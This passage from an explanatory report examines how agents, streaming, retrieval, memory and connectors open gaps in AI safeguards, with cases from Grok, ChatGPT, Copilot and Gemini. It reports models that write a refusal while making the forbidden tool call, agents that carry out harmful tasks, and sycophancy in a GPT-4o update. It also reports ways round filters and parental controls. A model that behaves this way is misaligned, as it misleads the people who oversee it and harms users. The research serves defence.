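Microsoft comes closest to covering the whole route. In Foundry, its service for building AI applications, a guardrail can scan four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. On 6 June 2026, Microsoft still classed the tool call and tool response scans as a preview and offered them only for agents. A list from April 2026 names eight tools that support these scans, including Bing search and SharePoint, and Microsoft notes that controls "won't take effect" for any other tool. Two further controls have no effect on agents.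 A developer can therefore add a control in Foundry and see it in the configuration even though it never runs.

In Foundry, an agent's guardrail also completely replaces that of the underlying model, so the agent loses any protection the developer set on the model but didn't repeat on the agent. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose violence filter covers the user's words and the final answer from low severity upwards but has no controls for tools. Nothing scans that agent's tool calls or tool responses for violence, however strict the other settings are.

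| Product | What the check leaves out | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Converse interface (AWS) | Tool definitions, arguments and results | 8 November 2026 |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Image generation models | 13 October 2026 |
| Agents SDK (OpenAI) | Input to later agents, output of earlier ones | 25 November 2026 |
| Agents SDK for JavaScript (OpenAI) | Hosted tools and built-in computer, command and file-editing tools | 19 March 2026 |
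| Foundry guardrails (Microsoft) | Tool steps without their own controls, audio models such as Whisper, agents built outside Foundry's agent service | 6 June 2026 |
| Foundry tool controls (Microsoft) | Any tool outside a list of eight | 9 April 2026 |

These products change quickly, so some of the older rows may already be out of date. The rows also describe what developers can buy, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Amazon's own assistants may work differently internally.

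### Moving the checks to the tools

OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that carries out the action. In the shop, a check attached to the payment tool would provide complete mediation for refunds, because it would run no matter which agent requested the refund or how many agents came before it.

AWS's blog post proposes three checks in addition to the ordinary guardrail. The first screens incoming material before it reaches the model, the second screens the arguments before a tool runs, and the third screens the tool's result before the agent uses it. In the poster example, the second check would cover the search terms and the description of the picture, and the third would cover the customer records. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes a similar arrangement that validates tool calls before they reach the application and results before they reach the model.

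The repair can also have gaps. AWS's sample code checks an argument to a tool only if it is a plain string, so a list of customers' names would pass unchecked. It also checks only the text in a tool's result, not pictures. AWS offers the code as a starting point, and a developer who copied it unchanged would be wrong to assume that it checks everything passed to and from a tool.

Running checks at a shared gateway reduces the need to copy them into each agent. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes an option that Amazon had added by July 2026, in which a gateway for tool calls runs the Bedrock checks and decides whether to allow each call. One rule then covers every agent that uses the gateway, but it would not cover tools that an agent can call directly.

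Someone also has to notice that a new tool needs a check. In Microsoft's guided set-up, which is in preview, developers list the tools and data an agent uses, and the software places controls at the matching points. This helps at the start, but it is harder to keep the controls complete when another team adds a connector months later and nobody repeats the set-up questions.

More checks add delay. Microsoft estimates 50–100 milliseconds for each point where a check runs. An agent that calls ten tools one after another passes 22 such points, counting the user's input and the final output, so checking all of them would add roughly one to two seconds to its answer. Few users would object to that in a long research task, but it would be noticeable in a voice conversation.

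They also block more legitimate material. In *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, JDA (2026) described a forensic engineering firm whose agent searched its records of workplace accidents. When staff asked about forklift cases, the factual descriptions triggered the violence filter and the answer failed. A filter tuned for what people type into a chat may work poorly on database records. AWS suggests matching the check to the tool, for example with strict filtering for web search and lighter rules elsewhere. This reduces the problem but adds settings to maintain.

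Companies may respond to these costs by moving only some checks to tool calls. In October 2025, OpenAI offered a separate guardrails library that checked for prompt injection before and after each tool call, but its checks for personal data and jailbreaks stayed at the initial input and final output.

A check in the right place can still fail to run. In April 2026 Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explained that if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The response then contains an error message, which helps only if the developer's software looks for it. OpenAI, by contrast, recommends that agents doing security work not go ahead with an action if its review times out. Letting requests through keeps a product running during a fault, which may be reasonable for an assistant that writes recipes but is harder to defend for one that can send money.

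A safeguard's log can expose the data that the safeguard hides. AWS's filter can mask names and email addresses in an answer instead of blocking the answer. The response gives the same stop reason either way, so developers have to turn on tracing to tell masking from blocking, and the trace contains the original, unmasked values. A developer who turns on tracing to confirm that masking works therefore creates a second copy of the data. AWS warns developers not to store traces alongside ordinary responses.

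### Answers that appear before the check is finished

Chat assistants often stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still generating it. Whether an answer is harmful may depend on how it ends, so a filter that checks the whole answer can classify it only after the user has read most of it. If the developer turns streaming off, the same filter can block the answer before anyone sees it, so this is a feature interaction.

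One response is to check each small piece of text before releasing it. AWS and Microsoft both do this by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* acknowledges that this check delays the answer somewhat. The protection is also limited, because the user already has the first four pieces when the filter stops the fifth, and a filter that judges small pieces can miss a meaning that builds up across them.

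Checking a streamed answer in smaller pieces catches a violation sooner but takes more calls to the filter. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a gateway that passes text to Amazon's filter, gives the example of checking 50 tokens at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. By default, Kong's policy checks only input, so unless the developer changes that setting, the filter doesn't check answers at all, whether or not they are streamed.

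Both suppliers also let developers show text immediately while the filter runs. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters (around 170 words) of the offending passage. In its sample, someone asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service has already sent the 991-character flagged passage by the time the filter for copyrighted text stops the answer.

| Design | What the user may see before a block | Main cost |
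|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | Nothing, except a partial result in rare cases | The longest wait |
| Check piece by piece | Earlier pieces that passed | Some delay, and many filter calls if the pieces are small |
| Show first, check alongside | Up to about 1,000 characters past the violation with Microsoft's filter | The app has to remove text that people may have read |

Microsoft tells developers who choose the third design to delete flagged text from the screen. Deletion helps with a slur or a long passage of song lyrics, but much less with a phone number, and not at all if software has already acted on the text. AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in this mode, presumably because it can't mask what it has already sent. Microsoft also says that its promise to defend customers against copyright claims might not cover text that the filter flags late.

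The same choice exists for input checks, where the stakes are higher. To save time, OpenAI's Agents SDK for JavaScript starts the agent and its input guardrail together by default. If the guardrail rejects the input, the agent may already have run tools. Developers can make the agent wait for the guardrail, which is probably the better default for any agent whose tools change something in the world.

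### Grok's image editor and its several entrances

A product can also offer the same capability through several routes and guard only some of them. This happened in January 2026 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On Musk's social network X, people could reach Grok's image tools by replying to the Grok account or through other menus. They could also reach them in a separate app and on the Grok website.

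At the end of December 2025, users were asking Grok to undress real women and children in photos. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, sampled 20,000 images that the Grok account had produced between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal attire, most of them women.

On 9 January Grok began telling users on X that image generation and editing were for paying subscribers only. The reasoning was that a subscriber with a credit card on file is easier to identify, but experts, regulators and victims did not consider this a solution (Fortune, 2026). The standalone app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). TechSpot found that even within X, the restriction blocked free users only when they asked for images in public replies to Grok. X's desktop site still offered them image editing, and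 so did its app if they pressed on a picture.

Late on 14 January, X announced stronger measures. DW quoted the company's safety team as saying it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. It would also block everyone from generating such images "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" in places where they are illegal. In the quoted passages, the team did not mention Grok's separate app or website.

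Kurtenbach (2026) wrote in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that the next day the Associated Press could still use the editing tool without paying, through the "Edit image" button on X and on the Grok website and app. A free account in California also produced images of people in bikinis. Matthews (2026) reported in the Washington Times that staff at The Verge could still edit images that day. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, told Wired that the group could still make photorealistic nudity on the website "in ways that Grok on X cannot".

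The measures on X coincided with an improvement there. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that images of people in minimal attire had fallen to below 10% of the Grok account's output by 13–14 January. Those dates are mostly before the second announcement, so the drop probably came from the subscription rule or from changes that X had not announced. The figure covers only the Grok account on X. The website and the app were producing far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts, and nobody had a comparable count for them. Tracking only the output on X would have made the problem look mostly solved.

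Governments acted before the same restrictions covered every route into Grok. By 15 January Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked it, the Philippines was preparing to do so, and California had opened an investigation. Britain and the European Union were examining possible breaches of their online safety laws, and the British regulator, Ofcom, said it would continue despite the new measures. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding generated images of people who appeared to be minors, which it passed to French regulators. The phrase "legacy media lies" had been xAI's first reply to questions from the press.

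The gaps persisted. Briefly's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* summarises a later test in which a reporter uploaded photos of himself. Grok removed his clothes in the app, in its chat on X and on the website, which required no account. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that, months after the January pledge, Wired examined hundreds of public links on the Grok website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos made without consent. Some had appeared on X only days before. People could therefore make an image on the less restricted website and post it on X, where the restrictions applied.

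This was probably not an oversight for long. The reports of 9 January described the open app, and the statement five days later still left it out. Grok also had a "spicy mode" meant for explicit content, so xAI had a commercial reason to keep the app's rules looser. The case is better evidence of how a safeguard that covers only one route fails than of a company overlooking a gap.

A rule in the image generator would be harder to avoid, because every route through the product has to use the generator. The rule could block sexualised edits of real people and still allow explicit pictures of invented adults, so spicy mode could have continued. The generator would have to recognise real people and would sometimes get this wrong, but its mistakes would be the same on every route. AWS offers developers a similar control that lets an organisation make a guardrail compulsory for every model call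 from its account.

### Age limits that belong to an account or an app

Parental controls depend on the product identifying its user as a child. OpenAI introduced them for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. A parent links their account to a teenager's and can then set quiet hours or turn off features such as memory, voice and image generation. Linking also applies stricter content rules to the teenager's account.

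These settings apply to the account, but anyone can use ChatGPT without signing in or open another account. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested the controls that week and got around them in about five minutes by logging out and using a new account. OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager unlinks the two accounts, but logging out doesn't unlink them, so the parent's screen would still show the controls as active. OpenAI had said at the launch that the controls were not foolproof.

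In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate the age of people on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The system considers a person's stated age along with signals such as the age of the account and the times of day it is used. Accounts that probably belong to someone under 18 get the teenage protections, and adults whom the system misjudges can prove their age with a selfie. A false birth date is therefore no longer enough on its own to avoid the protections. But a new account has little history to judge, and a parent's settings, such as quiet hours, don't carry over to it. For signed-out use, a simpler fix is to apply the teenage rules to everyone until they sign in, though this also restricts adults who prefer not to have an account.

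Grok's kids mode failed for a different reason. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to the Grok app, including Ani, a sexualised anime character. TIME reported that users could reach Ani even with kids mode on, so the setting evidently did not apply to the new feature. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for children, reported that parents could turn on kids mode in the mobile app but not on the website or on X.

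Kids mode would be safer if it used a list of allowed features instead of a list of blocked ones. Ani would then have stayed hidden until someone at xAI decided the character was suitable for children.

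## How search, tools and memory weaken a model's trained refusals

A trained refusal is part of the model, so it remains in place when content bypasses an outside filter. In the shop with two agents, the refund agent would keep its refusals even after its input guardrail stopped running. But models learn to refuse mostly from written conversations, and this training may not carry over when a feature changes what the model reads or produces.

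In a plain chat, a model asked to help with a fraud reads little more than the request. In a product with more features, the software may join the request with tool descriptions, search results, stored facts about the user and a long history into one text, all of which affects the model's answer. To refuse, a model with tools must also avoid producing the tool call that would carry out the request, as well as declining in words.

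### Early comparisons of chatbots and agents

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks for agents, such as ordering a fake passport. Each task needs two to eight tools, all harmless imitations. The researchers also reworded 76 of the tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer without tools, and compared how often four models refused.

| Model | Refused as an agent | Refused in chat |
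|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

All four models refused more often in chat, but some of the difference may come from the rewording. A second test avoids this problem because the tasks stayed the same. The team only switched on a setting, which many suppliers offer developers, that requires the model to call a tool. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate fell from 83.7% to 63.3% and GPT-4o's from 48.9% to 40.5%, while Claude 3 Opus's hardly changed.

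The gap was wider for agents that operate a web browser. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on 100 harmful behaviours in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that GPT-4o went along with 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, without any special wording. Kumar and colleagues report that an agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of the behaviours, and one built on o1-preview pursued 63, after people rewrote the requests to be more persuasive. The rewritten requests are jailbreaks, so the rise from 12% to 74% is better evidence that the browser weakened the refusals.

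Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?*, identified three causes of this vulnerability in how developers build web agents: placing the user's request in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), producing actions over several steps, and feeding the model a running record of pages and past actions. They also warn that many tests use mock-up websites, which could give misleading results.

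### Refusals fall when tools are merely visible

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the possible causes more carefully. They kept the wording of the AgentHarm requests the same and turned a chatbot into an agent one step at a time. First, they added a system prompt that encouraged tool use but supplied no tools. Then they showed the model the tools but told it to answer in words. Finally, they told it to use the tools. They tested eight open models, which anyone can download.

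| Model | Plain chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
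| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

The percentages are refusal rates. The agent-style prompt alone made little difference, but every model refused less once it could see the tools, even when instructed to answer in words. The refusals return when the tools are removed, so by that rough test this is a clear feature interaction. The sizes of the drops are less certain than their direction because the two measures of refusal may not match exactly. A separate model judged the written answers, while in the conditions with tools the team checked for calls to the relevant ones.

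The team also found that activity inside the models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones whether or not tools were present. With tools, however, the signal of harm had to be considerably stronger before a model refused. Training a model to refuse harmful requests when it has tools would therefore probably help more than teaching it more about which requests are harmful.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how many individual refusals disappear when a model gets tools. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and defined 20 forbidden actions, such as calling a tool without the approval it requires. Their main measure is:

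Δ = |{t ∈ R : unsafe(t)}| / |R|

R is the set of requests that the model refused in chat, and unsafe(t) means that the model took a forbidden action on the matched request when it had tools. If a model refuses 100 requests in chat and takes a forbidden action on 20 of them when it has tools, Δ is 20%. Rarely refusing in chat doesn't by itself raise or lower a model's score, because Δ counts only the requests it refused.

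Among five open models, Δ ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-70B, which refused the most in chat, lost 23% of its refusals. The versions with tools named specific tools, so wording may again explain a little of the difference.

Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but this seems to be because it used tools less in general, not because it had better judgement. It called tools for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, and every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

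Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off when they strengthened the signal inside the models associated with refusing. This nearly eliminated unsafe tool calls, but only at settings that also stopped harmless tool use or made the answers worse.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can also write a refusal and carry out the forbidden action in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for such cases in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The requests concerned protected data or restricted actions in six regulated fields, and most used a jailbreak technique. They compared the final written answer in each run with the tool calls the model had made, and did not run a separate chat test.

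When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden tool call. The rate for Claude was 7.2%, and the other four models fell in between. Even with a safety reminder in the system prompt, the six models produced a total of 219 runs in which a written refusal came with a forbidden tool call. In some of GPT-5.2's runs, the written answer masked personal details while the tool call contained the real ones.

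This failure is especially hard to notice because the user reads a refusal, and a company that reviews only written answers would record the run as a success.

Under a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other models did so in 21–33%. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools, since it made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11–24% of the time. But making no tool call is the right response to a plainly harmful request, so this explanation weakens Claude's result less than it might seem to. It would matter more if Claude also avoided tools when people needed them.

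Blocking forbidden tool calls with a control outside the model reduced the personal data that reached the written answers, by 6 to 31 percentage points under a neutral prompt. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls.

### Search and retrieved documents

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the user's question. This makes answers more accurate, and a company might expect a carefully chosen collection to make them safer too.

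An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether retrieval makes models less safe, using 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. A safety classifier judged the answers, and a document counted as harmful only if two models agreed. Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval.

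| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With harmless documents | With at least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents were rare, but they made unsafe answers much more likely. Almost 95% of the retrieved document sets were harmless, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came after it retrieved one of those sets. In some cases the model misused harmless information. For instance, it turned a document about climate change denial and how to counter it into a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added harmful details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

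Gemma-7B's apparent improvement is misleading. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions in a separate test, far more than any other model, because it was poor at finding answers in the documents.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues compared four small open models and GPT-4o-mini with and without search, using both Wikipedia and the open web. They also tested versions of the open models whose refusals had been deliberately disabled. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without search, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96% to 85–89%. On another set, Mistral with a web agent refused 47%, about the same as its version with refusals disabled (46%).

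A single retrieved document was enough to make Llama 3.2 refuse noticeably less often. Retrieving ten documents at a time over four rounds of searching made only a small further difference, and a much more accurate search did not make the model less safe.

### Whether harmless documents are enough

Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens a model's safety. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because the agents also received instructions to search and answer. The experiment by An and colleagues has the same problem, because it told the models to answer from the documents.

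In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open models harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, or with unrelated harmless documents. If extra text alone were enough to weaken refusals, the unrelated documents should have weakened them.

Every model gave its safest answers when given unrelated documents. Depending on the model, the share of harmful questions answered correctly was 6–26% without documents, 41–91% with documents containing the answer, and 0.3–3.2% with unrelated documents. But part of this safety is superficial. The models often declined because the documents lacked the information, without objecting to the request, so they might well have complied if a later search had found the information.

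With documents on the same topic, three models were no less safe than without documents, Phi-4 was only slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more harmful answers. In one case, Qwen-2.5-7B refused a question about a chemical agent when it had no documents. When it was given related documents, its response said they didn't contain the answer, then supplied it from the model's own knowledge.

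Harmless documents can be enough to weaken refusals, but only if they are relevant and the model is susceptible. This does not fit easily with the rise that An and colleagues found in most of their models. The two studies used different models, questions and judges, and some documents counted as harmless in the earlier study may still have helped with an answer. The drop that Yu and colleagues saw may also be partly due to the agent set-up, because models refuse less when they can see tools, even before they have retrieved anything.

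Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite earlier work in which models answered harmful questions more readily after long inputs, and in which a model drifted from its usual behaviour during a harmless therapy conversation. Their own result suggests that length alone is not the cause, at least with only a few documents.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Search and tools also have benefits. Yu and colleagues found that search raised the average quality of Llama 3.2's answers to Wikipedia questions from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point scale, while its safety score on 250 harmless prompts stayed about the same. An and colleagues found that some jailbreaks that worked in plain chat failed once the model had documents. A company that removed search to protect refusals would give up a lot of accuracy.

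A safety reminder in the system prompt is the easiest fix, but its effect varies widely between models. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, it raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. Gupta and colleagues found that a reminder cut the share of lost refusals from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral-7B. Developers therefore have to test the reminder on the model their product uses.

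Tests by Rodríguez and colleagues show some signs of progress. The two Gemma 4 models lost 15.5 and 27.3 percentage points between plain chat and tool use, while the older Llama-3.1-8B lost 84.4. But Gemma and Llama come from different developers, and size didn't reliably help, since Qwen3-32B lost more than Qwen3-8B.

The evidence on commercial models is thinner. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left them out because sending the questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the problem when they were tested in February 2026, but newer models have since replaced them, so the results may overstate the problem in current products.

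### Memory and flattery

Researchers have studied the effect of memory mainly on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Avoiding sycophancy, like refusing a request, is a trained habit that can depend on the input.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, distinguishes several failures. An assistant may accept a false statement that suits the user's profile, endorse an exaggerated version of the user's values, or confirm a memory it never stored. For example, an assistant that remembers that its user is a committed vegetarian might agree with a false claim about the dangers of meat.

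The most direct evidence comes from *PersistBench* (2026), which compares five models on 200 questions, with and without the user's stored memories. All five were substantially less sycophantic without the memories, although they still failed about 30% of the time on average. The model that judged the answers was given the memories in both conditions, so it may have marked some answers as pandering to beliefs that the tested model had not been given. If so, the true effect of memory is larger than measured.

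Memory doesn't make every model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement with the user, but reports no such increase in Llama 4 Scout. One suggested reason is that Llama was bad at building profiles, so it may have had little information it could use to flatter the user. Information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either, though other forms of personalisation might.

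The design of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) can test whether the flattery depends on the facts in a user's profile or whether any profile would cause it. The model answers the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile, or with that of a very different person. If the other person's profile has the same effect as the user's own, deleting sensitive facts from memory won't help much.

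These experiments concern flattery, and they don't show that memory makes a model more willing to help with a crime. But a model's agreement can itself do harm when someone asks about a medical decision or a risky plan, and the user is unlikely to notice that anything has gone wrong.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update began reaching users on 24 April 2025 and the rollout finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

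OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Its early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

In the feedback change, OpenAI added a reward signal to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The new signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

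Adding a reward signal can weaken the influence of an existing one. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and a flattering answer scores 6. Training on that signal alone favours the frank answer. If users' ratings give the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9, and both signals count equally, the totals become 12 and 15, so training favours the flattering answer. OpenAI believes the changes similarly reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

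The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The later experiments make such an effect more plausible, though they can't show how much memory contributed to this update.

OpenAI's test results before the launch were mostly good. Its standard evaluations showed no cause for alarm, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But no launch test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while the harm here came from the model's sycophancy toward ordinary ones. Asking users whether they liked the answers was also a poor check, since people tend to like flattery.

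Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over these impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

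The sycophancy episode is probably a feature interaction, but OpenAI's account doesn't prove it. Proving it would require removing one change at a time to see whether the sycophancy disappeared, and the rollback removed all of them together. The new reward might have caused most of the problem even without memory or fresher data. The quick rollback was clearly better for users, and OpenAI could still have run the slower comparison internally afterwards.

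## How assistants and previews reopen data that privacy settings closed

Connectors and memory influence how a model answers and also give it access to private data. Users and administrators limit that access with privacy settings, but another feature of the same product can undo those limits.

A leak requires private data, a feature that can read it, and a way for it to reach someone who should not have it. In Zave's email example, the automatic reply revealed Bob's real address. A privacy setting usually blocks either the reading or the sending, because deleting the data would make the product much less useful. The leak returns when a different feature allows what the setting blocked.

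Deliberate theft from an AI assistant often works through prompt injection, for example in an email sent to the victim. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls it a "lethal trifecta" when a system has private data, reads material from strangers and can send information out. He argues that the only solution is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send information out is by far the easiest to restrict. An assistant that can't contact outside websites can still summarise its user's mail, which it couldn't do without reading the mail.

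### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a company's emails, documents and chats to answer employees' questions. Administrators can set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot from using sensitive emails and Office files that employees have given a label such as "Confidential". People with permission to read a labeled email can still open it themselves.

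In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails that it was meant to exclude. The dates here come from Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), an account by independent Microsoft 365 specialists. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft attributed it to a code error in an advisory on 3 February. The error let Copilot use labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, but other folders did not appear to be affected. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by 24 February.

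Few users were likely to notice the error, because someone who gets the summary they asked for has no reason to check the label on every source. According to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*, Microsoft did not say how many organisations were affected, but it classed the problem as an "advisory", which usually means a limited one.

Microsoft's defence was that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. In the same statement, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, it conceded that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is supposed to exclude protected content. Both claims can be true because the Microsoft 365 permissions that determine who may read an email still worked, while the separate policy that determines whether Copilot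 may process it failed.

The defence seems insufficient. Permissions already keep emails from unauthorised people, so a company that adds the policy presumably wants something more. It may worry that an employee will paste a summary into a presentation without noticing that part of it came from a confidential email.

An organization may also worry that someone will trick Copilot. In June 2025, Fortune reported on EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack bypassed protections meant to limit users to their own files. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said that no customers were affected. A policy that keeps the most sensitive emails away from Copilot limits the damage if someone finds another such flaw. For at least several weeks in 2026, two mail folders lacked that extra protection.

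Exposing sent messages was probably more serious than exposing drafts. Office365ITPros acknowledges an argument that drafts matter less because the user has not shared them with anyone. Sent messages often contain the rest of the conversation, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot could also read the incoming emails in those threads. If so, it could have summarised confidential text written by other people as well as the user's own.

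On the available evidence, this was closer to an ordinary bug than to a feature interaction. The policy exists only to restrict Copilot, so testing whether the safeguard holds without Copilot would be meaningless. The error would count as a feature interaction if a later change to Copilot or Outlook had opened the two folders to Copilot. Office365ITPros called for a report on whether the error had always existed or came from some change.

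The missing test would have been simple in either case. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so a tester could have put a labelled email in each folder and asked Copilot about it. The site ran a similar test after the repair, using a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The working policy therefore hides the contents of a labelled email but still lets Copilot reveal that the email exists.

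### Google keys that stopped being harmless

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. A shop that shows a Google map on its website puts its key in the page's code, where any visitor can read it. For over a decade Google told developers that these keys were not secrets, and it instructed those using Maps to paste the key into the page. This was reasonable, because the key mainly identified which project to bill.

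Gemini's programming interface, which lets developers use Google's AI models, accepted the same keys. When someone switched it on for a project, the project's existing keys could gain access to Gemini, including those already published on websites. New keys worked by default with every service enabled in the project. A stranger who copied a published key with this access could read files that the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini, and could use Gemini at the owner's expense. Leon described the problem in February 2026 in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, written for Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked keys.

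A key had identified the project that a request belonged to, but Gemini accepted it as proof that the sender could use the project's files. Call forwarding changed the meaning of "called user" in a similar way. Google did not warn the owners about the change. A colleague who switched on Gemini for an internal experiment could give a three-year-old Maps key access to the project's files without changing the website. Willison also thought this was very easy to do by accident.

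Switching Gemini off in the project makes the published key harmless again, so this is clearly an interaction between features. The stranger uses the key directly, without needing to trick an AI model.

To estimate the scale, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found 2,863 keys that Gemini accepted. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before Gemini's interface existed.

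The figure is a count of exposed keys, and it is unknown how many of them led to private files. Truffle Security tested one of Google's keys by requesting a list of available models, which confirmed that the key worked but did not open anyone's data. A project that had never stored files in Gemini had none to expose, although its owner could still have faced a bill. The search covered only one archive of web pages, so the total number of exposed keys was probably higher.

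Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After Truffle sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December. By 12 December it had begun to block exposed keys from accessing Gemini.

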